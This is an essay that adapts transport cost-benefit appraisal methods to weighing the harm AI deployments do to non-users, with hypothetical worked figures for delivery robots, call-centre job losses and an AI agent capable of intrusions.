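# Counting harm to non-users when deciding whether to deploy an AI system

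## Costs that fall on non-users, and how transport appraisal counts them

An AI system, like a road, affects people who never use it. Economists call a cost an externality, or third-party cost, when it falls on somebody outside the transaction and the price the user pays does not reflect it. Transport planners have more practice than most at estimating such costs before a decision. Their methods could in principle help an organisation decide whether to deploy an AI system, which means making it available by releasing a model or putting a product into service.

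A driver who sets out at eight in the morning pays for fuel and wear and spends her own time, but she doesn't compensate others for the fumes, the risk to a child crossing the road, or the seconds she adds to their journeys. If her car slows 1,000 others by half a second each, they lose 500 seconds in total, a bit over eight minutes, which she leaves out of her reckoning. A company that runs driverless taxis on the same streets is in the same position towards pedestrians, as is the developer of a voice-cloning tool towards people defrauded with it, and the operator of a data centre towards neighbours kept awake by its fans. These people are non-users, meaning that the system affects them although they neither use it nor have a contract for it.

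The economist Arthur Pigou gave the problem its standard form in 1920, as a gap between the private cost a decision-maker bears and the social cost everyone bears together. Vickerman (2024), in *The transport problem*, traces the later theory of congestion charging to that gap and to the Pigouvian tax, which is meant to close it.

A firm can undercount harm to non-users without being careless or greedy. Its accounts record fees and wages but leave out a stranger's lost savings unless a court, an insurer or a regulator makes the firm count them. That mostly happens when the victim can show who caused the harm and has lost enough to make a claim worth bringing. The firm's appraisal (the assessment it makes before deciding) therefore tends to include all of the revenue but only some or none of the losses to non-users. The firm will also undercount benefits to non-users, such as when a system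 prevents crashes that would have hurt people who never paid for it.

### The arithmetic

Cost-benefit analysis is the usual way to count costs to non-users. The analyst lists a proposal's effects on everybody, estimates each one against a baseline (what would happen without the proposal), values as many as possible in money, and compares the totals. Mackie, Worsley and Eliasson (2014), in *Transport appraisal revisited*, say that this society-wide view is what separates cost-benefit analysis from commercial appraisal.

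In a hypothetical example, a firm wants to replace delivery vans in one town with pavement robots for five years.

| Effect, compared with keeping the vans | Who gains or loses | £ million |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery fees | Firm | +5.0 |
| Value to customers beyond what they pay | Customers | +2.0 |
| Injuries to pedestrians | Non-users | −2.4 |
| Blocked pavements and delay | Non-users | −1.2 |
| Less van noise and exhaust | Non-users | +0.3 |
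| Robots, staff and maintenance | Firm | −4.0 |
| Total | | −0.3 |

Each figure comes from a simple multiplication. For instance, 240 minor injuries at £10,000 each give the £2.4 million. The firm expects a profit of £1.0 million (5.0 minus 4.0) and goes ahead. Counting the benefit to its customers raises the gain to £3.0 million, but also counting the harm to people on the pavement turns it into a net loss of £0.3 million for the town.

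That bottom line is the net present value, the present value of all benefits minus that of all costs. Present value is the worth today of a sum that arises in a later year. Rye, in *Transport appraisal*, a textbook chapter, explains it with a savings account: £10 at 6 per cent interest grows to about £17.90 in ten years, so a benefit of £17.90 ten years off is worth £10 now. In symbols, with B and C for the benefits and costs of year t, and r for the discount rate (on which economists disagree a good deal):

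NPV = sum over all years t of (B_t − C_t) / (1 + r)^t

The benefit-cost ratio divides benefits by costs, whereas net present value subtracts costs from benefits. Mackie (2010), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Transport*, puts the users' gains, the operators' revenue, the environmental and safety effects and any wider economic effects in the numerator, and costs in the denominator. For the robots, the ratio is 3.7 divided by 4.0, or 0.93. A ratio below 1 means that society loses overall. Leaving out the effects on non-users raises the ratio to 1.75, which makes the robots look worthwhile.

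Harm to non-users appears in the numerator here, as a negative benefit. An analyst could as easily count the two harms as costs in the denominator, which would make the ratio 7.3 over 7.6, or 0.96, and leave the net present value unchanged. Moving the harms cannot change whether a ratio is above or below 1, but it can reverse the ranking of two options, so anyone comparing ratios should check that the analysts put the harms in the same place.

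Analysts also risk double counting. If the hum of a data centre keeps neighbours awake and lowers the value of their houses, the lost sleep and the lost house value are largely the same loss, so adding them together overstates the harm.

A positive total is also a weaker recommendation than it sounds. On one view that Mackie describes, a project passes if the gainers could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Nobody has to pay the compensation. Had the robots hurt only a quarter as many pedestrians, the total would have been +£1.5 million, and those pedestrians would still have been hurt, with nothing to show for it. (A rival school gives losses more weight when poorer people bear them.)

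### From the Victoria Line to routine guidance

Cost-benefit analysis came to transport from American flood-control and military work, and British economists first tried it on the M1 motorway in 1960. It became well known in Britain through a study of the Victoria Line, a new underground railway across central London. Fares then depended on distance, so a more direct route would have reduced total fare income, and the line was bound to fail a commercial test. *The Price of Everything and the Cost of Nothing* (Fowler, Tennent and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in 1962 the chairman of London Transport commissioned two economists, Christopher Foster and Michael Beesley, to make a social case for the line. They counted the time passengers would save and the benefit to people who kept driving, who would face less traffic as other drivers switched to the train. According to Worsley and Mackie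 (2015), in *Transport Policy, Appraisal and Decision-Making*, they found a positive net present value.

In 1968, during construction of the £84 million project, a minister told Parliament that he expected a return of about 10 per cent, including social benefit. According to Hansard, the official record, fares would cover running costs and make only a small contribution to interest.

Foster and Beesley's client wanted the Victoria line built, and effects on non-users entered British public transport appraisal as extra benefits for a promoter to claim, well before anyone used them to count harm. When the line opened in 1969, a *Financial Times* writer quoted by Fowler and colleagues called such calculations "so arbitrary that virtually any type of project could be justified". *The Victoria Line 30 years on* (Mann, Bailey and colleagues, 1995) found the opposite fault. It reran the appraisal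 with actual construction and operating data, and again with the best methods then available, and concluded that the calculations still missed some of what people valued in the line.

The Roskill Commission, which the government set up in 1968 to choose a site for London's third airport, took the method much further. The geographer John Adams calls its exercise the largest cost-benefit analysis up to that time. It took two and a half years, cost £1.2 million and ended, as Needham recounts in *Maplin*, with a recommendation for Cublington in rural Buckinghamshire. The analysts notoriously valued the Norman church at Stewkley at £50,000, the sum for which it was insured against fire. That figure measures what the owner would receive after a fire, which is a poor guide to what the church is worth to everyone else. Peter Self, a professor of public administration, called the whole appraisal "nonsense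 on stilts". His serious objection was that when analysts translate political and ethical disagreements into technical language, they give them a precision they never had.

The government rejected Cublington and chose Maplin Sands in the Thames Estuary, which had ranked thirteenth on the Commission's long list. A new government abandoned Maplin in 1974, when its estimated cost had reached £650 million, more than double that of the next alternative. Overruling the analysis therefore produced no airport. Self was right about the church, but the traffic forecast was probably the more serious mistake, and valuing churches more carefully would not have corrected it. The Commission expected 56.6 million passengers at London's airports in 1980, but after an oil shock only 40 million came.

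After hostile public inquiries into road schemes in the mid-1970s, the British government asked an advisory committee to review its appraisal methods. The committee's 1977 report, which Worsley and Mackie call arguably the most influential piece of work on the practice of transport appraisal, recommended keeping cost-benefit analysis for effects officials could price and taking explicit account of the environmental and other effects they could not. British appraisal has included both parts ever since.

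### What enters the ratio and what stays in words

Officials now work from two sets of rules. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026) covers appraisal across all departments. It defines social value as the value a proposal brings to residents of the United Kingdom, and recommends an appraisal summary table that shows priced effects, unpriced effects, risks, public finances and the distribution of gains and losses side by side. The Transport Analysis Guidance (TAG) is a more detailed manual for transport.

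The Department for Transport's *Transport Appraisal Review* (2026) describes how TAG treats environmental effects. Analysts measure effects on air quality, noise and greenhouse gases, give them a monetary value, and include them in the benefit-cost ratio. They score effects on landscape, townscape, historic environment, water, biodiversity and environmental capital on a qualitative scale. These scores are not converted into money, but they still inform the final judgement of value for money.

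Putting a price on an effect on non-users includes it in the appraisal, but may barely change the result. In Shropshire Council's *Analysis of Monetised Costs and Benefits* for a road scheme, greenhouse gases appear as −10,681 and avoided accidents as +4,705, while time and cost savings for travellers exceed 214,000 in the same units. Total benefits of 209,116 divided by costs of 74,547 give a ratio of 2.81. Without the greenhouse gas line, it would be about 2.95.

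Rye thinks readers may treat an effect as less important if analysts describe it in words instead of pricing it. The evidence is mixed. Mackie and colleagues describe a study of which road schemes the incoming British government of 1997 chose to keep. The benefit-cost ratio had no significant influence on the choice, but noise, landscape and heritage did, although analysts priced none of them at the time. By the early 2010s, almost all of the department's spending went to schemes in its top two value-for-money categories, which meant a ratio above 2 after officials had adjusted it for unpriced effects. Unpriced effects could still influence decisions under that system, but only to the extent that officials adjusted the ratio for them.

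In May 2026 the panel gave TAG a favourable review overall, calling it a "sophisticated and state of the art" procedure, comprehensive enough to support the use of benefit-cost ratios in spending decisions across a wide range of projects. Its criticisms were mostly about how TAG is used. It said that analysts give project costs too little scrutiny, that economic assessment often comes after planners have settled the design, and that the documentation has become hard to follow. The panel had also heard that final decision-makers may give the results little or no weight.

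This endorsement gives only limited support for using the method to count harm to non-users. The Department for Transport's review panel treated the methods and values for environmental effects as outside its scope because they draw on work with other departments, so it gave no detailed opinion on the lines of the table where most non-users appear. Its confidence rests mainly on the treatment of travel time, traffic and wider economic effects.

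### How far the comparison with AI goes

Some harm from AI closely resembles harm from traffic. A driverless taxi fleet covers a known number of miles, a data centre draws a metered amount of power, and an automated phone agent makes a logged number of calls. When each mile, unit of power or call carries a small chance of a small harm, the transport method applies almost unchanged. The expected cost is the amount of activity multiplied by the rate of harm and the value of one harm.

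Estimating the rate of harm is the difficult part. British engineers can predict crashes on a new road fairly confidently, Rye writes, because they have so many past accidents to work from. Predictions for railways are much less certain, since rail accidents range from minor derailments to catastrophes. AI has no loss record of comparable age or size. Driverless vehicles are the closest to the road case, because both miles and crashes can be counted. Fraud is the furthest from it, because victims seldom know whether the fraudster used a model, or which one.

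Roads also have a fixed location, so the noise of a bypass reaches only a few streets, and the people who live there are easy to find. A developer who publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) exposes people in every country to possible harm. An analyst who followed the Green Book and counted only UK residents would leave out about 99 per cent of the world's population.

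A highway authority can close a lane or lower a speed limit, but nobody can recall copies of a model once other people hold them. Mackie considers formal appraisal most useful for large, irreversible initiatives, and finds the practical case for it weaker where planners can proceed in small, reversible steps, as with bus timetables. By that standard, an open release of weights warrants a full appraisal more than a hosted service that its developer can switch off. But Mackie also finds cost-benefit analysis strong on marginal changes to an established network and weaker on investments that reshape a whole economy. The most consequential AI releases could be both irreversible and economy-wide, so the method would be least reliable where an appraisal is most needed.

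It is also an open question who would carry out such an appraisal for AI. A government that builds a road also answers to the people who will live beside it. An AI developer decides whether to release a model and on what terms, a business decides whether to build it into a product, a public body decides whether to use it on citizens' claims and records, and a regulator may permit, restrict or forbid a use. The UK government's appraisal rules bind departments and their arm's-length bodies when a proposal involves significant public spending, and officials should also apply them to new regulations. The rules do not oblige a private company to count its effects on strangers. Ports and airports may be a closer precedent than roads, because they are more commercial and cost-benefit analysis has traditionally played a smaller part in decisions about them.

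Nobody appears to have published a full appraisal of an AI deployment that follows the method used for transport projects, which is to list the effects on non-users, price them and weigh them against the benefits. Companies may have done this privately. Fagan, Gong and Ulmer (2026), in *AI for the People*, do propose a four-step framework for organisations adopting AI, which starts by listing the risks and ends by including them in the cost-benefit analysis.

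## Setting the baseline and estimating how much harm reaches non-users

Suppose a developer has built an AI agent, a model that can operate a computer by itself for hours at a time, and must decide how to make it available. The agent is good at maintaining software and therefore also at breaking into it. Most of the organisations it could break into will never have used it. The case and its figures are hypothetical, but anyone appraising a real case would have to take the same steps before putting a money value on anything.

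### The options

An analyst who asks only whether to release the agent will miss ways of getting most of the benefit with less harm. The UK government asks its officials for a shortlist of about five options: carrying on as now, doing the minimum that would meet the objective, the option that looks best so far, a more ambitious version of that option, and a less ambitious one. For the agent, the shortlist might look like this:

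| Option | What the developer does | What it can still change later |
|---|---|---|
| No release | Keeps the agent to itself | Everything |
| Delay | Waits, say, six months while others prepare | Everything, until the release date |
| Restricted access | Runs the agent on its own servers for vetted customers | It can monitor, tighten or withdraw access |
| Staged release | Lets defenders in first, then widens access | It can stop before the last stage |
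| Full release | Publishes the weights | Nothing about copies already downloaded |

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a boundary beyond which a developer loses operational control, and only full release crosses it.

Staged release looks like the natural compromise, but it works only under a fairly tight condition. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a window in which selected defenders get a model before the public does. They gain a real head start only if they finish deploying protection before attackers obtain an equivalent tool by some other route, and before the public release. Suppose defenders finish at an average rate of μ per year, attackers find a substitute at an average rate of λ per year, and the window lasts τ years. With constant rates, the chance of a head start is

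P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Commey's benchmark for well-resourced attackers is λ = 0.95, which means they need a little over a year on average. If defenders need six months on average (μ = 2), a six-month window works about 52 per cent of the time. Doubling the window raises this to only 64 per cent, because the attackers use the extra months too.

Commey assumed these rates rather than measuring them. In his simulations, each of four policies (controlled access, a defenders' window, and open weights with or without safeguards) was best under some assumptions, so an analyst has little reason to rule any of them out in advance. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic model of the same decision, gives some support to staging. When attackers and defenders both moved from GPT-4o to the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview, attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defenders'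 welfare, which depended on their lead over the attackers, hardly changed. The inputs came from a panel of language models standing in for experts, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

### Whose losses count

The British rule of counting only UK residents also excludes visitors. Officials can make exceptions, for example for service personnel posted abroad or for countries that receive aid.

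The rule could reverse the result for the agent. Suppose a British developer makes £50 million in profit from the release, which causes £200 million of losses to non-users, 4 per cent of them in the UK. If customers' benefits are left out, an appraisal limited to UK residents shows a gain of £42 million, while a worldwide one shows a loss of £150 million. A full worldwide appraisal would count customers abroad on the same terms as victims abroad. Every country with an AI industry could approve releases by counting only its own residents, then suffer harm from releases approved elsewhere.

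British practice already has a remedy at the local level. A local authority appraising a local scheme must consider whether it significantly affects other parts of the UK, and must show any local total next to the national one. An AI developer can similarly show a national total next to a worldwide one. A government department may be required to base its decision on the national figure, but its minister would at least see how much the decision harms people in other countries.

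### What would happen without the release

The government calls the baseline "business as usual" and warns officials that this does not mean doing nothing, since people go on pursuing their aims. In the agent's case, attackers keep using the tools they have, defenders keep patching, and other companies keep releasing models. Economists call whatever would have happened anyway "deadweight" and credit or blame a proposal only for what it adds.

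An AI baseline can change within months. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones in cybersecurity by six to seven months. Suppose the agent is at the frontier, a full release would add £40 million a year to non-users' losses, and an equivalent open model will arrive in six months whether or not the agent is released. The release would then cause roughly £20 million in losses, plus any damage that outlasts the six months. An analyst who used today's tools as the baseline for ten years would attribute £400 million in losses to it.

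The same reasoning reduces the benefits a developer can claim. If a rival's agent would do the harm from month seven, it would also do most of the useful work from then on. A developer that subtracts the harm the rival would have done anyway should also subtract the benefits the rival would have provided, and reviewers should check that it has.

The UK government also advises officials to show each option's costs and benefits in absolute terms, without setting business as usual to zero. This matters more for AI than for roads. If losses from intrusions double every year for reasons that no single release explains, a table that shows only the differences between options will contain small numbers and omit the doubling.

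### If a rival would release it anyway

AI developers call additional harm "marginal risk", meaning the difference between the risk with a model and the risk under some baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several baselines in use: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. It reported in October 2025 that at least six of thirteen published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to a competitor's model as a baseline. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, the company could relax its safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to rigorously confirm that this had happened, judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, and announce the change. Its safeguards would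 also have to remain more protective than the rival's.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that a model adds little risk if it only replicates what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere. An appraisal that ignored this would attribute harm to each release that the release did not cause.

"They would get it anyway" may be true of a state intelligence agency but not of a bored teenager, because some groups are more likely than others to find a substitute. In Commey's model, if a group finds substitutes at rate λ, the chance that it still lacks one after t years is e^(−λt), which is also the share of the agent's capability that a release adds for that group. After one year the share is 39 per cent for well-resourced attackers and 50 per cent for ordinary defenders, who search more slowly (λ = 0.70). It is close to 100 per cent for opportunists, who would never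 look for a substitute.

Williams and colleagues add three conditions for the argument to apply to misuse. The attackers must know that the rival's model is dangerous, they must be able to switch to it easily, and the two models together must be no more useful to them than one. The researchers doubt the first two and think the third is unlikely to hold. The argument fails for accidents, because a second chatbot that gives bad medical advice harms its own users and the people around them, whatever the first one does. A company also has to judge a rival's capabilities and safeguards from outside, and it may struggle to judge even its own.

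The larger problem arises when every developer uses this argument. Suppose ten developers have equivalent agents, and the first release would raise non-users' losses by £40 million a year while later ones would add nothing. Each developer expects the other nine to go ahead, correctly calculates that its own release changes nothing, and records zero harm. The ten appraisals therefore add up to zero, even though non-users lose an extra £40 million a year. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who has been employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause disease. Each mine's operator can argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions hold all five operators liable.

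Small increases in risk also add up. If ten successive releases each raise the risk by 3 per cent over the previous level, the total rises by 34 per cent, even though each developer can reasonably call its own share minor. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this shifting baseline with the practice in mature safety-critical industries, which mostly judge a system against fixed criteria and a stable baseline. European transport regulation does compare new systems with existing ones, but under a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, a new system must be no more dangerous than the best existing one. Under that rule, an AI developer could not justify a release by showing that it is no more dangerous than a careless rival's system.

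The baseline can also be circular, because companies choose their release dates partly in response to each other. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that if companies may count the risk they expect from competitors in the baseline, each could behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

Anthropic has moved towards the collective view of risk, but its promise is looser as a result. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the company used to commit to keeping the absolute risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. It dropped that commitment because, if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones could set the pace. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. This is a reasonable account of how little one company can achieve by holding back,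 but it does not reduce the joint harm.

The appraisal should therefore include both quantities. A developer can use the difference from what rivals will probably do to estimate what it would achieve by holding back alone. A regulator decides for all ten developers, so it should use the difference from a world in which none of them releases, which measures what a common rule would achieve. A fixed date is a workable substitute for this second baseline. One threshold in Anthropic's policy, for example, refers to a world with only the best models of 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's periodic risk reports assess both overall and marginal risk. Whichever baseline analysts pick, they should state the increase as a number of people or pounds rather than a percentage. As *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes, a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far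 worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from sharks.

### Losses, transfers and price changes

Some losses to non-users are somebody else's gains. Economists call a payment a transfer when nobody supplies a good or service in return, as with taxes, grants and fines. A transfer makes society as a whole neither richer nor poorer. UK officials may leave transfers out of the totals or enter them on both sides, but entering them on both sides distorts the benefit-cost ratio. For example, benefits of 6 and costs of 3 give a ratio of 2, but adding a transfer of 3 to each side lowers it to 1.5.

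Price changes often transfer money from one group to another. When a data centre pushes up the local price of electricity, households pay more for the power they already used, and much of the extra money goes to generators that would have produced that power anyway. The higher bills are mostly redistribution, though the fumes from the additional generation are a real loss to non-users. An appraisal should still show the higher bills, since the households did not agree to pay them, but adding them to the total would overstate the loss.

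Theft fits the definition of a transfer because the thief gains what the victim loses. Taken literally, the definition would count only the victim's time, distress and repair bills as harm. It is more sensible to ignore the thief's gain and count the victim's whole loss. An appraisal limited to UK residents already excludes the gain of a thief who lives abroad, but a worldwide appraisal has to state that it is excluding the gain.

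Lost jobs are the hardest case. Suppose a firm replaces 100 call-centre workers, each paid £28,000 a year, with an AI system that costs £800,000 a year and answers the same calls. After six months, the workers find new jobs that pay £25,000 a year, and the work they do there is worth what they earn.

| £ million | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm: wages saved | +2.8 | +2.8 |
| Firm: cost of the AI system | −0.8 | −0.8 |
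| Workers: old pay lost | −2.8 | −2.8 |
| Workers: new pay | +1.25 | +2.5 |
| Total | +0.45 | +1.7 |

The wages saved and the wages lost cancel out, so the net gain over two years is £2.15 million, the output of the workers' new jobs minus the cost of the AI system. The workers are still £1.85 million worse off. An analyst would find a gain of £4 million by counting only the firm's saving, or a loss of £5.6 million by counting only the lost pay.

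Unemployment also harms people beyond their lost income. Wellbeing studies cited in the UK government's guidance find that people out of work are less happy than people in work, even when everything else is held constant. This unhappiness is a real loss and belongs in the total, but redundancy pay doesn't because it is a transfer.

The result depends on the workers finding new jobs. Under the principle of full displacement, British officials assume that whoever fills a job created by a proposal leaves another job to do so, which means that the proposal does not raise national employment. Applied to AI, the same reasoning implies that people who lose jobs find others, so national employment does not fall. This seems reasonable for one call centre in a large city, but doubtful when a single release removes the same job at thousands of firms within a year and those workers all look for new ones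 at once. If the 100 workers needed eighteen months to find work and then earned £20,000, the two-year gain of £2.15 million would become a loss of £0.6 million. UK officials can depart from the assumption if they have compelling evidence and their chief economist agrees, and a widely used AI model is a good candidate for such an exception.

Displacement also reduces how much harm a restriction prevents. If restricted access turns away 100 attackers and 80 of them carry on as effectively with another model, the restriction has stopped 20.

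### From uses to people harmed

Analysts estimate the harm from traffic fumes by tracing the pollution from the exhaust pipe to the people it makes ill. They call this method the impact pathway, and its steps apply to an AI agent with little change.

| Step | Traffic fumes | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Vehicle-miles | Sessions in which somebody runs the agent |
| Exposure | Who breathes the fumes, and how much | Systems that an attacker tries to enter |
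| Response | Extra illness per unit of pollution | Share of attempts that succeed |
| Number harmed | Extra cases of illness | Extra organisations broken into |

Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, calls the events between a deployment and the resulting injury the "chain of harm", and attributes harm to AI only where a direct link connects it to the system's behaviour. Written as a formula, the pathway becomes:

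harm = uses × rate of harm per use × share falling on non-users × loss per case − baseline harm

Suppose that after a full release people run the agent 200 million times a year. One session in 1,000 is an attempted intrusion, and 2 per cent of attempts succeed, which gives one intrusion per 50,000 sessions, or 4,000 a year. In 10 per cent of these the victim is one of the agent's own users, for example a customer whose copy an attacker has hijacked. That leaves 3,600 intrusions against non-users. At a placeholder loss of £20,000 each, the gross harm to non-users is £72 million a year.

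The baseline needs a different method, because nobody can count sessions of an agent that does not exist. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates yearly damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success, first with little or no AI use and then with AI. In the hypothetical case, the baseline is attackers using the tools they have now.

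| Per year | No release | Full release |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 400 | 500 |
| Attempts per attacker | 300 | 400 |
| Attempts that succeed | 1.5% | 2% |
| Intrusions | 1,800 | 4,000 |
| Of which non-users (90%) | 1,620 | 3,600 |
| Loss at £20,000 each | £32.4 million | £72.0 million |

The release adds £39.6 million, close to the £40 million assumed earlier. No single input rises by more than a third, but intrusions more than double because the increases multiply. We can also check the two ways of estimating attempts against each other. Multiplying 500 attackers by 400 attempts each gives 200,000 attempts, the same as one in 1,000 of 200 million sessions. If the two totals differ, at least one of the inputs is wrong.

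The same table can be used to estimate the harm under restricted access. Suppose that no new attackers join in, but 100 of the existing 400 get hold of the agent through stolen or resold accounts while the rest keep their old tools. The 100 with the agent achieve 800 intrusions and the other 300 achieve 1,350. Non-users then lose £38.7 million, £6.3 million more than the baseline, whereas a developer that assumed its vetting worked perfectly would have estimated no increase.

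Estimates of this kind are still rough. Murray, Quarks and colleagues built nine cyberattack scenarios, and in seven of them the AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk. No single factor explained the increase across the scenarios. Nine security experts supplied estimates for one scenario, and they disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attempts, than about probabilities. For the other scenarios, the researchers used language models to simulate experts, and these tended to give lower figures than the human experts. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

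If each attacker might make anywhere from 200 to 800 attempts after a full release, the added harm ranges from £3.6 million to £111.6 million, with all other inputs unchanged. An honest appraisal gives that range and identifies attempts per attacker as the input that produces it.

The estimate also becomes outdated as users adapt a published model, connect it to new tools and find uses that nobody tested. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore observes that a comparison on release day is not enough to determine how much harm will follow, and recommends new tests after any material change.

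### The harm from one more use

A rate such as one intrusion per 50,000 sessions is an average. A release adds sessions, and the added sessions may cause more or less harm than the average.

Driving is the classic example. The economist William Vickrey argued in *Automobile Accidents, Tort Law, Externalities, and Insurance* (1968) that when two cars collide, either driver could have prevented the crash by staying at home. Each driver's presence therefore accounts for the whole crash, although each driver bears only part of the cost. Suppose there are kN² two-car crashes, where N is the number of cars and k is a constant. Ten per cent more cars then cause 21 per cent more crashes. The average is kN crashes per car, but one more car adds about 2kN, twice the average.

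In *The Accident Externality from Driving* (2006), Aaron Edlin and Pinar Karaca-Mandic used insurance data from US states to estimate how much an additional driver raises other drivers' insurance costs. In California, they found that a typical additional driver raised those costs by a total of $1,725 to $3,239 a year. The effect was quite small in states with little traffic. A trial of delivery robots or driverless taxis on quiet streets measures the harm at low density, so scaling up its results to a whole city will probably underestimate the harm.

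*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a firm that chooses how widely to deploy AI (α) and how much to spend on security (d). Its expected loss from a breach is proportional to α²/(α + d), since wider deployment makes a breach both more likely and more damaging. If security spending stays fixed, one more unit of deployment adds (α + 2d)/(α + d) times the average loss per unit. This multiple is always between 1 and 2, and equals 1.5 when α and d are equal. Choi also shows that when breaches hurt outsiders too, limiting deployment is warranted under a wider range of conditions than the firm's own losses would suggest. A hospital's security budget, for instance, does not account for harm to its patients.

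Harm from attacks by agents could grow faster or slower than use. More attackers may overwhelm the staff who investigate fraud or repair systems, so that each additional attack does more damage. But attackers also compete for the same badly defended victims, who tend to improve their defences after the first intrusion, and this reduces the damage from each additional attack. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger. Until somebody does, an analyst can calculate the total twice, once with harm proportional to use and once with harm proportional to the square of use, and see whether the recommendation changes.

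### Cheaper use brings more use

A new road attracts traffic that did not exist before, an effect transport planners call induced demand. Gilles Duranton and Matthew Turner, in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (2011), found that driving in US metropolitan areas rises roughly in proportion to the length of interstate highway lanes. The UK government tells officials to look for the same effect in energy use, where a household that saves money on heating may spend part of it on more heating.

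Appraisals of AI are at least as vulnerable to this problem, since prices fall quickly and one person can start many sessions. Suppose better safeguards halve the agent's rate of harm per session while its price also halves. If each 1 per cent fall in price increases use by about 1.5 per cent, the number of sessions rises to 2.8 times its earlier level and total harm rises by 41 per cent, even though the developer can truthfully report that the agent is twice as safe per use.

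Attackers also respond to costs. An attempt that costs £100, succeeds 1.5 per cent of the time and brings in £5,000 has an expected return of £75, so a rational thief would not make it. If an agent cuts the cost to £20, the same attempt becomes profitable, even if the attacker is no more skilled. Tests of what a model can do will not reveal this change.

Induced use also has benefits, but each new use brings a smaller gain than an existing one. Transport analysts value a new trip at about half of an existing traveller's saving, because some new travellers were almost willing to travel at the old price and others barely find it worthwhile at the new one. If the price of a session falls by 40p, each new session is worth about 20p to its user. Spreading the £39.6 million of added harm over 200 million sessions gives about 20p of harm to non-users per session. If the agent is priced at its running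 cost, the extra sessions would then leave society no better off.

### What the incident counts can support

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The centre considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and thought good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen.

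This suggests more attempts, as induced demand would predict, with less sign of new kinds of attack. The resold access also shows that hosting a model does not prevent all misuse. If ordinary precautions would stop most of the attacks, part of the cost to non-users is what they spend on those precautions, even when nobody breaks in.

Nippon.com reported in *Double Trouble* (November 2026) that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. At that pace, the regulator would receive about 1,600 reports in October, roughly 1,400 more than in a spring month.

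It would be a mistake to count those 1,400 reported breaches as harm from AI, because many are thought to involve AI but nobody has said how many. The number of reports can also jump if one flaw in widely used software exposes hundreds of firms, or if firms become more willing to report breaches. Even a reliable total for breaches involving AI would not show which model the attackers used or whether they would have succeeded without it. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) say that quantitative risk models are hard to validate partly because little data links actual harm to AI.

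Incident databases do not supply the missing data. Hoffmann worked with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,200 cases in which AI did harm or nearly did. The cases come from journalism, so the collection overrepresents those that attract attention. It also does not record how often people used the systems without incident, so an analyst cannot use it alone to calculate a rate of harm per use.

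National counts are more useful as a check on forecasts. Murray, Barrett and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts ten times the baseline damage while yearly totals stay flat, which would be a good reason to review the model. The count in Japan is some evidence against any spring forecast of little change.

The developer's own records are probably the best source for the missing attempt rate. A company that hosts an agent can log sessions, blocked attempts and closed accounts, while one that has published the weights sees none of this. Restricted access or the first stage of a staged release can therefore provide the rate that the hypothetical appraisal relied on so heavily, but only for attackers who got access and whom the company noticed.

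## Putting money values on death, injury, noise, pollution and carbon

An analyst needs a money value for each death and injury among bystanders to add that harm to the same total as revenue and running costs. Transport departments have published such values for decades. The values apply easily to AI because a pedestrian's broken leg is the same injury whether a person or a computer was driving. But they vary between countries, and the American figure for a death is between four and five times the British one.

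### The value of a statistical life

Few people can name a price for their own certain death, but most people trade small risks against money all the time. Imagine a hazard that gives each of 100,000 people a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying this year, so that on average it kills one of them. If each would pay £20 to remove it, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life:

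£20 ÷ (1 / 100,000) = £2,000,000

The value of a statistical life puts a price on small reductions in the risk of death across a large group, not on any particular person's life. In a group of 100,000 people, nobody knows in advance who would have died. The figure isn't relevant to what a rescue service should spend on a trapped miner or what a court should award a widow.

Most economists use wages to estimate the value people place on a small change in their risk of death. If workers in a job with an extra 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of death earn £500 more than similar workers in safer jobs, the implied value of preventing one death is £5 million. This assumes that the workers know the risk, that they could have taken the safer job, and that nothing else explains the £500. But dangerous jobs are often also dirty or remote, and the people who mind danger least are the most likely to take them.

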